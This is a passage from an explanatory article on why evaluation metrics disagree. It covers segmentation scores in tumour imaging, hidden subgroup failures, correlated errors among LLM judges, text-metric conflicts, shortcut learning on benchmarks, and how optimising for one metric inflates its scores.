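|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 mL | 30 mL | 100 mL | 0.70 | 0% |
| Model B | 40 mL | 0 mL | 140 mL | 0.83 | 40% |

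With the study's thresholds of 0.80 for Dice and 25% for volume error, model A fails only on Dice and model B only on volume. Model A may have missed a whole 30 mL tumour and marked 30 mL of bladder, where tracer also collects, and its total volume would still be exactly right.

In the held-out analysis, false positives and false negatives added up to 71.9 mL per patient on average, and 24.3 mL of that cancelled out in the total volume. Patients with high Dice and an inaccurate volume tended to have more false-positive than false-negative volume, like model B's patient. In many patients with low Dice and an accurate volume, the errors cancelled out. The balance between these two groups can differ by type of scan. With a tracer that binds to prostate cancer, 74 of 368 patients were discordant, and 62 of those had low Dice and an accurate volume.

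The formulas also show that at a Dice of 0.80, the predicted volume can be anywhere from 33% too low to 50% too high. Only a Dice above 0.89 rules out a volume error of more than 25%, and the median patient in the held-out analysis had a Dice of 0.83. A low volume error doesn't guarantee any minimum Dice, since two outlines of equal size that don't overlap have a volume error of 0% and a Dice of 0.

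Cancellation also affects the averages. In the five-model comparison, 67% of the error volume cancelled out for each of the two leading models, compared with 42% for BAMF, so part of the leaders' advantage on volume comes from errors that happen to balance.

### Lesions that every model missed

All five models missed the same 1,620 lesions. If each model had missed lesions independently at its rate in the table, we would expect all five to miss only about 16 of the same lesions. Over 90% of the 1,620 lesions were less than 15 mm across and absorbed little tracer.

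Dice and volume error reflect missed lesions poorly because both count volume. In the held-out analysis, entirely missed lesions contributed a median error of only 0.3% of a patient's true tumour volume, compared with 15.7% from lesions that the model found but drew too large or too small. Comparing the models would not reveal the lesions that all of them missed. In 236 of the 489 patients, every model missed at least one lesion, but there were only three patients in whom every model had a volume error above 25%.

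The figure of 16 is based on the assumption that all lesions are equally hard to find, but the smallest are harder because they are close to the resolution limit of PET. The excess therefore need not mean that the models share a defect that better training could remove. Some of the shared misses may also be stray fragments in the reference labels, though not all of them, because shared misses also occurred among lesions larger than 1 mL. All the scans in the five-model comparison came from one hospital centre, so the proportion of shared misses could be different elsewhere.

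### Hidden stratification

A model can fail on a subgroup such as small, faint lesions without much effect on its average. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the general problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class such as "lung cancer" contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model may perform very differently.

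Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A standard chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Since 80% of the positive cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

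A second aggregate score might not have revealed the problem. On hip fractures, another model had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the fractures. Both figures are excellent, but the model found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Both metrics averaged over the same mix of cases, and the common, easy cases dominated the results.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can label them in advance, which works only for subgroups they think of. A reviewer can search the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. An algorithm can also group similar cases and report the groups with many errors. Their simple clustering method separated patients with and without drains fairly well, but had little success on a set of bone X-rays.

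Later work has developed the algorithmic approach. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on about 22,000 chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and camera position. Across 15 groups that an algorithm discovered, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and the share of enlarged hearts the model found ranged from 10% to 98%.

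The method itself produced some of that spread. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, and one group consisted almost entirely of images that the model classified as positive. The model was therefore bound to detect nearly all the enlarged hearts in that group and to produce many false positives. AUC depends less on the classification threshold, and it still ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, so the disparities are probably real but smaller than the most extreme figures suggest.

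*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out another limitation of clustering. Training encourages a network to discard variation that seems irrelevant to its task, so grouping cases by the network's internal features may miss a failure that depends on a discarded property of the image. Some training methods improve a model's results on its worst group, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they generally assume developers know the groups or can approximate them.

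Language models have a similar problem with rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that larger models and more data improve average performance, but failures on rare facts, minor languages and uncommon diseases persist. In one study it cites, open-weight models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant symptoms.

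### Rankings and single outputs in language work

Language benchmarks can also agree on rankings while disagreeing on individual cases. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared how experts and crowd workers chose the better of two answers, using answers from six language models. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of 2,885 comparisons where the members of each group agreed among themselves. Yet both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order.

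The opposite verdicts largely cancelled out, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, while the largest gap between adjacent models was eleven points. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. Identical rankings may therefore show only that the models differ a lot.

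Correlations can mislead for a related reason. Suppose a weak translation system produces outputs that score 0.3 or 0.5 on a metric and 0.2 or 0.4 on a human check, with all four combinations equally common. A strong system's outputs score 0.7 or 0.9 on each, again with all four combinations equally common. The correlation between the metric and the check is 0 within either system, but 0.83 if an evaluator pools the outputs of both. The metric separates the two systems but gives no information about which of a system's translations are better.

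Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, found this pattern in real data. They had ten systems translate 5,624 lines of film and television dialogue between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each line, an LLM judge answered a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions on meaning, tone and social fit. They compared the share of criteria each translation met with its scores on four established translation metrics. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 when they pooled all the systems, but were close to zero within each of the two strongest systems.

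One of those systems was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of its translations that a metric rated in the top quarter, 10.3% to 12.2% met at most 60% of the checklist, depending on the metric. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% met at least 90% of it. Another system, Google Translate, produced a Korean sentence that met only 2 of 23 criteria, mainly because it sounded too cold for the situation, yet one metric rated it in its top quarter.

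The failure rates depend on an imperfect judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also produced these translations and wrote the checklists. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 75% of items (kappa 0.40). The scores rose by 12 to 19 percentage points for three of the four target languages when adjusted to match the annotators, so some of the apparent failures are probably acceptable translations. However, the annotators had not seen the original sentences and could not judge every criterion well either.

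A correlation can also shrink because a strong system's outputs vary less. This may explain part of a similar trend in the PET study, where the correlation between Dice and volume error was −0.74 for BAMF, the weakest of the five models, and −0.47 for the strongest. Whatever its cause, a weak correlation makes the metric a poor guide for someone deciding which of a single system's outputs to trust.

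*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems but below 0.5 with ratings of single segments. Segment-level correlation is also ambiguous, because it can be calculated in several ways. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the annual competition in translation research has at different times pooled all translations, compared translations of the same sentence, and compared translations by the same system. Only the last method tests whether a metric can find one system's bad outputs.

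### Three metrics with the same wrong preference

Metrics can also agree on which model is best and be wrong. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally. They look for circuits, small parts of a network that perform a particular task. To test a circuit, they replace the signals in the rest of the network and measure how closely the output still matches the intact model's.

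*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three metrics for judging circuits that automated methods had found in language models. One metric compares the full set of output probabilities, and the other two compare the margin between correct answers and alternatives. The study paired circuits of equal size and checked which one in each pair better reproduced the behaviour on new prompts. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), the worse circuit ranked higher on all three metrics.

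That share understates how unreliable the agreement was, because its denominator includes many comparisons in which the metrics disagreed or the circuits performed equally well. In the 6,574 comparisons where one circuit was better and all three metrics ranked the same circuit higher, they were wrong 21% of the time. Each metric alone was wrong in 32% to 35% of the comparisons with a better circuit, so unanimity did make an error less likely. But if the metrics had erred independently at those rates, a unanimous ranking would have been wrong only about 12% of the time. Most of the unanimous errors were small, with a median loss of one percentage point of performance, though the loss reached five points in 144 cases.

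The three metrics probably share a source of error because the researchers calculated all of them from the same altered runs of the network. In these runs, replacing the signals around the circuit changes its inputs, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better with the changed inputs. To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 cases in which the first metric was wrong and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the metric's ranking of the circuits, and the reversal also held on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case and had no matched random control, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not show how much of the problem it accounts for.

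### Independence and number

Adding more metrics or judges helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this with an effective number. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors are uncorrelated, ten judges count as ten. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand judges give less evidence than three independent ones. The formula describes how precisely a panel's average error is known, but it does not predict how often the panel's majority is right.

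Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

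Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated an effective number of 2.2 for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

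*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) qualifies its own results by noting that hard cases can produce shared errors even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping the cases by how much the 100 people disagreed on them. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained at most 13.5% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But the adjustment would miss any cases that are hard for language models and easy for people. Whatever causes a shared error, someone relying on a unanimous verdict won't see it.

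Averaging has the same limitation, because it doesn't cancel shared errors. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a test in which AI systems predict scientific measurements, the systems tended to be more accurate on tasks where they agreed more. But on one cancer task, eleven of them agreed with a correlation of 0.90 and scored only 0.27 on average.

Independence is not enough if the judges are inaccurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they do so individually with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

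p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, about 2.5% when the correlation is 0.3, and at most 5%. In their experiments, choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more diverse panel of eleven.

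Metrics are independent when their errors come from different sources, for example because they use different units of analysis, separate tests or different sets of labels. The agreement between Dice and volume error in the PET study is good evidence about which of the five models outlines tumour volume best on average in those scans. It cannot show that the outline for a single patient is accurate or that a model finds small lesions. Adding IoU would not help, because it can be calculated from Dice. A count of missed lesions ranks IKIM first and CW nnU-Net fourth. But all these metrics rely on the same reference labels, so a tumour that both the model and the annotators overlooked will not count as missed in any of them.

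## What do conflicting text metrics reveal about a language model?

A conflict between text metrics may mean that a language model answered in the wrong language, made a claim its source does not support, or took a shortcut that happens to work on the benchmark. It may also mean the answer was fine and one metric was too strict. Each kind of metric misses different errors, so it matters which one gave the high score.

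### How four kinds of metric score an answer

Suppose a question asks whether a drug is safe for children, and the reference answer is "The drug is safe for children." One model incorrectly replies "The drug is not safe for children", while another correctly replies "Yes, young patients can take it."

Exact match, the simplest word-overlap metric, gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Both replies get 0. BLEU gives partial credit. It calculates the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of these shares, with a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. For replies this short, it makes sense to stop at two-word sequences. The wrong reply shares 6 of its 7 words and 4 of its 6 two-word sequences with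 the reference, so it scores √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76. The right reply shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

Some meaning-similarity metrics use a neural network to turn each text into a single embedding (a list of numbers), then take the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore compares individual words instead. It matches each word of the answer with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities, then does the same for each word of the reference and combines the two averages. The scores depend on the network. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 0.95, because context slightly changes a word's embedding, and "not" has a similarity of 0.5 with its closest match. The wrong reply then scores 0.92. If the words of the right reply have an average similarity of 0.6 with their closest matches, that reply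 scores 0.60.

An LLM judge reads the answer along with instructions about what to look for, and a human rater does much the same.

| Metric | "The drug is not safe for children" | "Yes, young patients can take it" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, up to two-word sequences | 0.76 | 0 |
| BERTScore, with the assumed similarities | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Competent LLM judge | Wrong | Right |
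| Human rater | Wrong | Right |

Word-overlap metrics give low scores to valid paraphrases, and both BLEU and BERTScore can give a high score to a sentence in which a single word reverses the meaning. LLM judges usually handle such cases better, but Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that their scores change with the wording of the instructions and that they can score long or polished answers above accurate ones. Human raters can overlook a plausible falsehood on a subject they do not know. They are also expensive, so many studies use very few.

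### English copies with a perfect score

Many people in India type their own languages in Latin letters. In romanized Hindi, for example, "how are you?" is *aap kaise hain*. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite 142 English exchanges, each a query and a response, in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They compared each rewritten response with the English original using BERTScore and the cosine similarity of embeddings from the multilingual model BGE-M3.

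One of the four, Qwen3.5-35B, returned the English text unchanged in 16 of its 142 Telugu responses and at least 19 of its Kannada ones. English was the right output for a few prompts, such as requests to correct an English email, but most of the copies were complete failures. The Telugu copies scored a perfect 1.000 on both metrics, while the model's real attempts at romanized Telugu averaged 0.67 in cosine similarity. The metrics agreed on the copies because both measure closeness to the English original and neither checks the language. A conflict appeared only when a native speaker scored one of the copies 0 out of 12.

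Across all of Qwen's outputs, the share of English words in the response correlated with BERTScore at 0.955 and with cosine similarity at 0.805. For this model, the meaning-similarity metrics mostly measured word overlap.

Gemini 2.5 Flash instead slipped into Telugu script in 24 of its Telugu responses, sometimes for whole paragraphs, and such responses still had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.84. Qwen also got stuck 13 times repeating a word or phrase, and those outputs scored between 0.38 and 0.72. Simple rules can catch all of these failures, and Sharma and colleagues used such rules to set the scores of invalid responses to zero. Gemini's Telugu average is 0.630 with its 25 zeros and would be about 0.76 without them (0.630 × 142/117), close to GPT-5.5's 0.794.

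Three native speakers, one for each language, rated 72 of the responses.

| Model | Native speakers (out of 12) | Cosine similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.73 | 0.790 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.30 | 0.786 | 0.656 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.91 | 0.686 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.48 | 0.641 | 0.587 |

Cosine similarity ranks the models in the same order as the speakers do. BERTScore puts Qwen slightly ahead of Gemini, although the speakers rated Gemini twice as highly.

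Sharma and colleagues stress that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by 1.43 points in the speakers' ratings but by only 0.004 on the metrics. But these figures are on different scales and come from different samples. The metrics cover all 426 responses per model, while the speakers rated an average of 18 per model, many of them selected because they looked like failures. GPT-5.5's lead is uncertain because each language had only one rater. The English copies are much stronger evidence, since anyone can confirm that they are in English.

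The two metrics also differed by more than 0.15 on 44% of the responses, so the study concludes that neither is reliable enough to serve as ground truth. Part of that gap comes from a difference in scale. For the two strongest models, cosine similarity averages 0.13 higher than BERTScore, so even a slightly unusual response can exceed the 0.15 threshold. To find the odd cases, an evaluator should first convert both metrics to ranks, or subtract each metric's average, and then look at the responses where a large gap remains.

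### Good answers that fail exact match

Exact match makes the opposite error. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) studied it in *SAGE-QA* using SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. A model has to answer from the passage, or decline if the passage contains no answer. On 10,000 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% on exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7%.

On the answerable questions, 888 of Claude's answers and 599 of Gemini's did not match any reference. An LLM judge, which had produced none of the answers, assessed each of these twice:

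- **Same meaning as a reference.** The judge received the reference answers and the model's answer, and scored how closely the meaning matched the best of the references.
- **Support from the passage.** The judge received the passage, the question and the answer, but no references. It scored whether the passage supported every claim and whether the answer was complete.

An answer passed a criterion if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1.

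| Judge's decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 310 | 242 |
| Passed only on meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Passed only on passage support | 536 | 321 |
| Passed neither | 37 | 31 |
| Total | 888 | 599 |

According to the judge, the passage fully supported about 95% of the answers that failed exact match. The most common score for meaning was "partial equivalence", which covers answers that add or omit something significant, so most of the answers that passed only on passage support were probably a little longer or shorter than the reference.

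Giving credit for meaning also reversed the ranking, putting Claude (92.8) ahead of Gemini (91.7). Giving credit for passage support left them nearly tied, with Claude at 97.96 and Gemini at 98.02.

The 95% figure may be too high. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that crowd workers wrote to look answerable although the passage does not answer them. When the models answered these questions anyway, the same judge passed 90% of Claude's answers and 92% of Gemini's. Either many of the benchmark's labels are wrong or the questions misled the judge too, and no human checked which. Sekharan and colleagues therefore treat the judge's verdicts as a way to find cases worth reading. A reviewer looking for real errors could start with the 68 answers that passed neither criterion.

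Metrics for detecting hallucinations, or unsupported claims, often conflict. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found mostly weak correlations among them. GPT-4 as a judge agreed best with human labels on average, scoring 0.74 where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. On two sets of dialogues, two other metrics were both correct in over 80% of cases, but only because they labeled every response a hallucination and most were hallucinations.

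Kulkarni and colleagues found a more informative conflict in the results for some of Google's Gemma models, which scored low on similarity to the expected text but did well with the GPT-4 judge. When the researchers read the outputs, they saw that these models often declined to answer. A refusal has little in common with the expected text, but it makes no false claims.

### High accuracy from shortcuts

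Benchmark accuracy can also conflict with a behavioural check, which tests what a model does under a chosen condition. The classic example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. They built a test called HANS, on which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it are right half the time. BERT, a leading model at the time, was 84% accurate on MNLI, the standard benchmark they had trained it on.

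| Shortcut | Example where it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The words appear there in an unbroken sequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
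| The words form a complete clause or phrase there | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Splitting the results by correct answer shows that BERT almost always answered "yes", although its average of 55% over the six groups would on its own suggest guesswork. Crowd workers were 75% accurate where the answer was "yes" and 77% where it was "no", so the "no" cases were not harder for people.

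The training data explain much of the failure. MNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that fitted the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT answered almost everything in HANS correctly, although it did not always do well on sentence types they had left out of the added data.

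*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned such checks into a general method called CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another in an airline review. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding an insult, which should not make a review look more positive.

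"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested three commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services were wrong 90% to 100% of the time. RoBERTa, a research model with 94.8% accuracy on a standard sentiment benchmark, misclassified only 7% of these sentences but 55% of cases like "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No."

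A model can have a high failure rate on a test for reasons other than the one the test's name suggests. RoBERTa failed 95% of a negation test with sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where the right answer is "neutral". But it also failed 82% of neutral sentences without any negation. Its training data had only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral only if the model was unsure. The negation test therefore mainly measured the effect of the missing neutral label.

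### Newer models on similar tests

The original HANS failure persists in models trained the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored between 1% and 10% on cases where the shortcuts fail. General-purpose language models do much better. GPT-4o, with no special training for the task, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). Its HANS score is above the 76% of the crowd workers but below the 97% of the three linguists in the HANS study.

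Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. Min and colleagues found that the diagrams made the model answer "no" more often. This helps on the cases HANS was built to test, so the higher HANS score is not evidence of better reasoning.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models by removing all the nouns from each sentence pair. People find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label. The study measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model retained:

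R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three possible labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% retains 65% of its accuracy above chance. The models that answered without reasoning first retained 36% to 70% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though on a smaller sample.

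To test whether the models had memorised MNLI, which has been public for years, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new items from recent text. All eight models retained more on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its telltale cues, such as a "not" in contradictions, and memorisation cannot explain this difference. The result shows that a good MNLI score is weak evidence of understanding, though it does not prove that the models ignore the nouns when they are there.

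Raw accuracy would have exaggerated the losses. When the MNLI items had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of them the same label. By raw accuracy, it retained only 22% of its performance, but the figure was 49% after the researchers corrected for its preference for that label.

Language models still make errors with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed their answer only 29% to 63% of the time when negation required it, and the problem also occurred in GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

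Another check is to find the simplest case that a model gets wrong. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2 could write complex simulation code but erred when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even number of ones. The horizon can also rank models differently than accuracy does. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters multiplied more accurately than the 1.5-billion-parameter version (79% against 76%) but had a shorter horizon (15 against 20). A single error sets the horizon, so small differences in it mean little.

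### When a new wording changes the answer

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, tested whether models still label a theorem true after it is reworded. They took 50 theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics, had GPT-4o reword each in up to seven ways, and asked nine models whether each version was true. All nine labelled 43 of the theorems true in their original wording. At least one rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 4.7% of those 43 theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 41.9%.

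In these rates, a theorem counts as a failure if the model fails any rewording of it. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of six rewordings would fail on 26% of theorems (1 − 0.95⁶), so the rates are much higher than the chance of an error on a single question. But random variation is not the main cause. When the researchers asked each question eight times, Haiku consistently gave the wrong answer to at least one rewording of 35% of the theorems it knew. The test could not reliably tell apart most of the models that fell between the two extremes.

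All the theorems were true, so a model that tends to answer "false" when a statement looks unfamiliar would also do badly. To examine this, the researchers made a false version of each theorem. Haiku accepted a rewording of 15% of the false statements it had originally rejected, but rejected a rewording of 40% of the true statements it had originally accepted. The higher error rate on true statements is consistent with a tendency to answer "false" when the wording is unfamiliar.

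The rewordings could also be wrong. One theorem is that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. In GPT-4o's rewording, a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The benchmark marked models wrong for correctly answering "false".

Thomas and Thomas looked for such errors by flagging any rewording that at least six of the nine models failed after accepting the original. Human annotators found that 7 of 15 rewordings with a changed connective, such as "exactly when" for "if", were faulty, and the rule had flagged all seven. Removing them cut the failure rate for this type of rewording from 22.2% to about 11%, so about half of the models' apparent weakness came from faulty test items.

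The same approach flagged 4 of 129 problems in MathCheck, an existing benchmark. Without them, GPT-4o fell from second place to last among four models, but it had led the next model by only one problem.

The rule misses a faulty rewording if the models give the expected answer anyway, and reading MathCheck by hand turned up four such cases. It can also flag a sound rewording if most of the models share a real weakness. Deleting that item would hide the failure, so someone has to read the flagged items before removing them.

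### What each conflict points to

The table lists the likely explanations by which measure is high and which is low.

| High | Low | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning similarity | Human rating | Wrong language, script or tone | Automatic language and script checks; a native speaker's reading |
| Word overlap or meaning similarity | LLM judge's score for support | A negation, a wrong detail or an unsupported claim | Each claim against the source |
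| LLM judge's score for support | Exact match | A valid paraphrase, a longer or shorter answer, or a lenient judge | A human reading of a sample |
| LLM judge's score for support | Meaning similarity | A refusal or a very free paraphrase | The share of refusals |
| Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy where a shortcut fails | Use of the shortcut, or a preference for one label | Matching cases where the shortcut works |
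| Accuracy on the original wording | Accuracy on rewordings | Dependence on wording, or faulty rewordings | The rewordings that most models fail |

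## What happens when a model is optimised for one of the metrics?

When developers optimise a model for one metric, its score usually rises more than the quality the metric is meant to measure. Other metrics may rise less, stay still or fall, unless they share the first metric's errors. A conflict that appears after optimisation can therefore mean that part of the gain is false. But a narrow metric can conflict with expert judgment even when nobody has optimised for it. The remedy in that case is a metric that measures more, whereas the remedy for optimisation is a metric that played no part in development.

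### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a metric's score is the sum of an output's true quality and a random error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance. A developer generates 20 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, its score will be 2.64 standard deviations of true quality above the mean score, but its true quality will be only 1.32 above the mean. The other half of the gain is error, because the output with the highest score is often one whose error raised its score.

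A second metric with equally large but independent errors would show an average gain of 1.32, the correct figure. If its errors correlated at 0.6 with those of the first metric, it would show a gain of 2.11. Evaluating with a second metric therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

Quality still improves in this simple model. Quality can fall if a wide search finds rare bad outputs that score very high. Developers have optimised translation systems for BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, and obtained absurd sentences with excellent scores.

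### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. A translation metric M normally computes

score = M(x, h(x), r),

where x is the source text, h(x) the system's translation and r a reference translation. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r).

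Optimising a model with one metric can interfere with its evaluation if the evaluation uses the same metric or one with related errors. The interference is direct when the first metric is used to choose among finished outputs, and indirect when it affects the model's weights, for instance through the selection of training data.

Pombal and colleagues studied the indirect kind by training a small language model to translate. They used 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for scoring highest on one of three metrics. The table gives the results for English to Chinese.

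| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

On each of the three metrics, the model trained on data selected with that metric scores best, so these scores cannot be used to decide which selection was best. But filtering probably does help, because scores improve over random data in all four columns, including BLEU, which was not used for selection.

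For direct interference, the researchers used minimum Bayes risk decoding. A model generates several candidate translations, here 20, a metric scores each one against the others as references, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. COMET, like BLEURT, is a neural metric, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

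| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. Earlier research suggests that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when COMET scores differ by over one point, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this overstates the benefit when COMET was used to choose the translations. The fall in BLEU may overstate the harm, since BLEU gives low scores to good paraphrases. In earlier studies, people generally preferred translations chosen this way to those from greedy decoding, so the method can improve quality even while it inflates the COMET score.

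LLM judges have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose translations from Chinese to English, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, also scored these translations slightly better than the greedy ones, so anyone who compared only the two judges would have concluded that the translations had improved.

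### A third of the translations

Averages don't show how unevenly the distortion affects individual translations. Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving a 7-billion-parameter translation model. When they replaced it with a 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric for selection, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of the translations.

When they kept the small model but chose its outputs by COMET, the two metrics still moved in the same direction on about 63% of the translations. On about 33%, COMET rose and chrF fell. The remaining 4% or so were ties or cases where chrF rose and COMET fell. Total disagreement had grown only moderately, but COMET was now the higher-scoring metric for the new translation in nearly all of it. Where chrF had not changed, COMET was almost two points higher on average.

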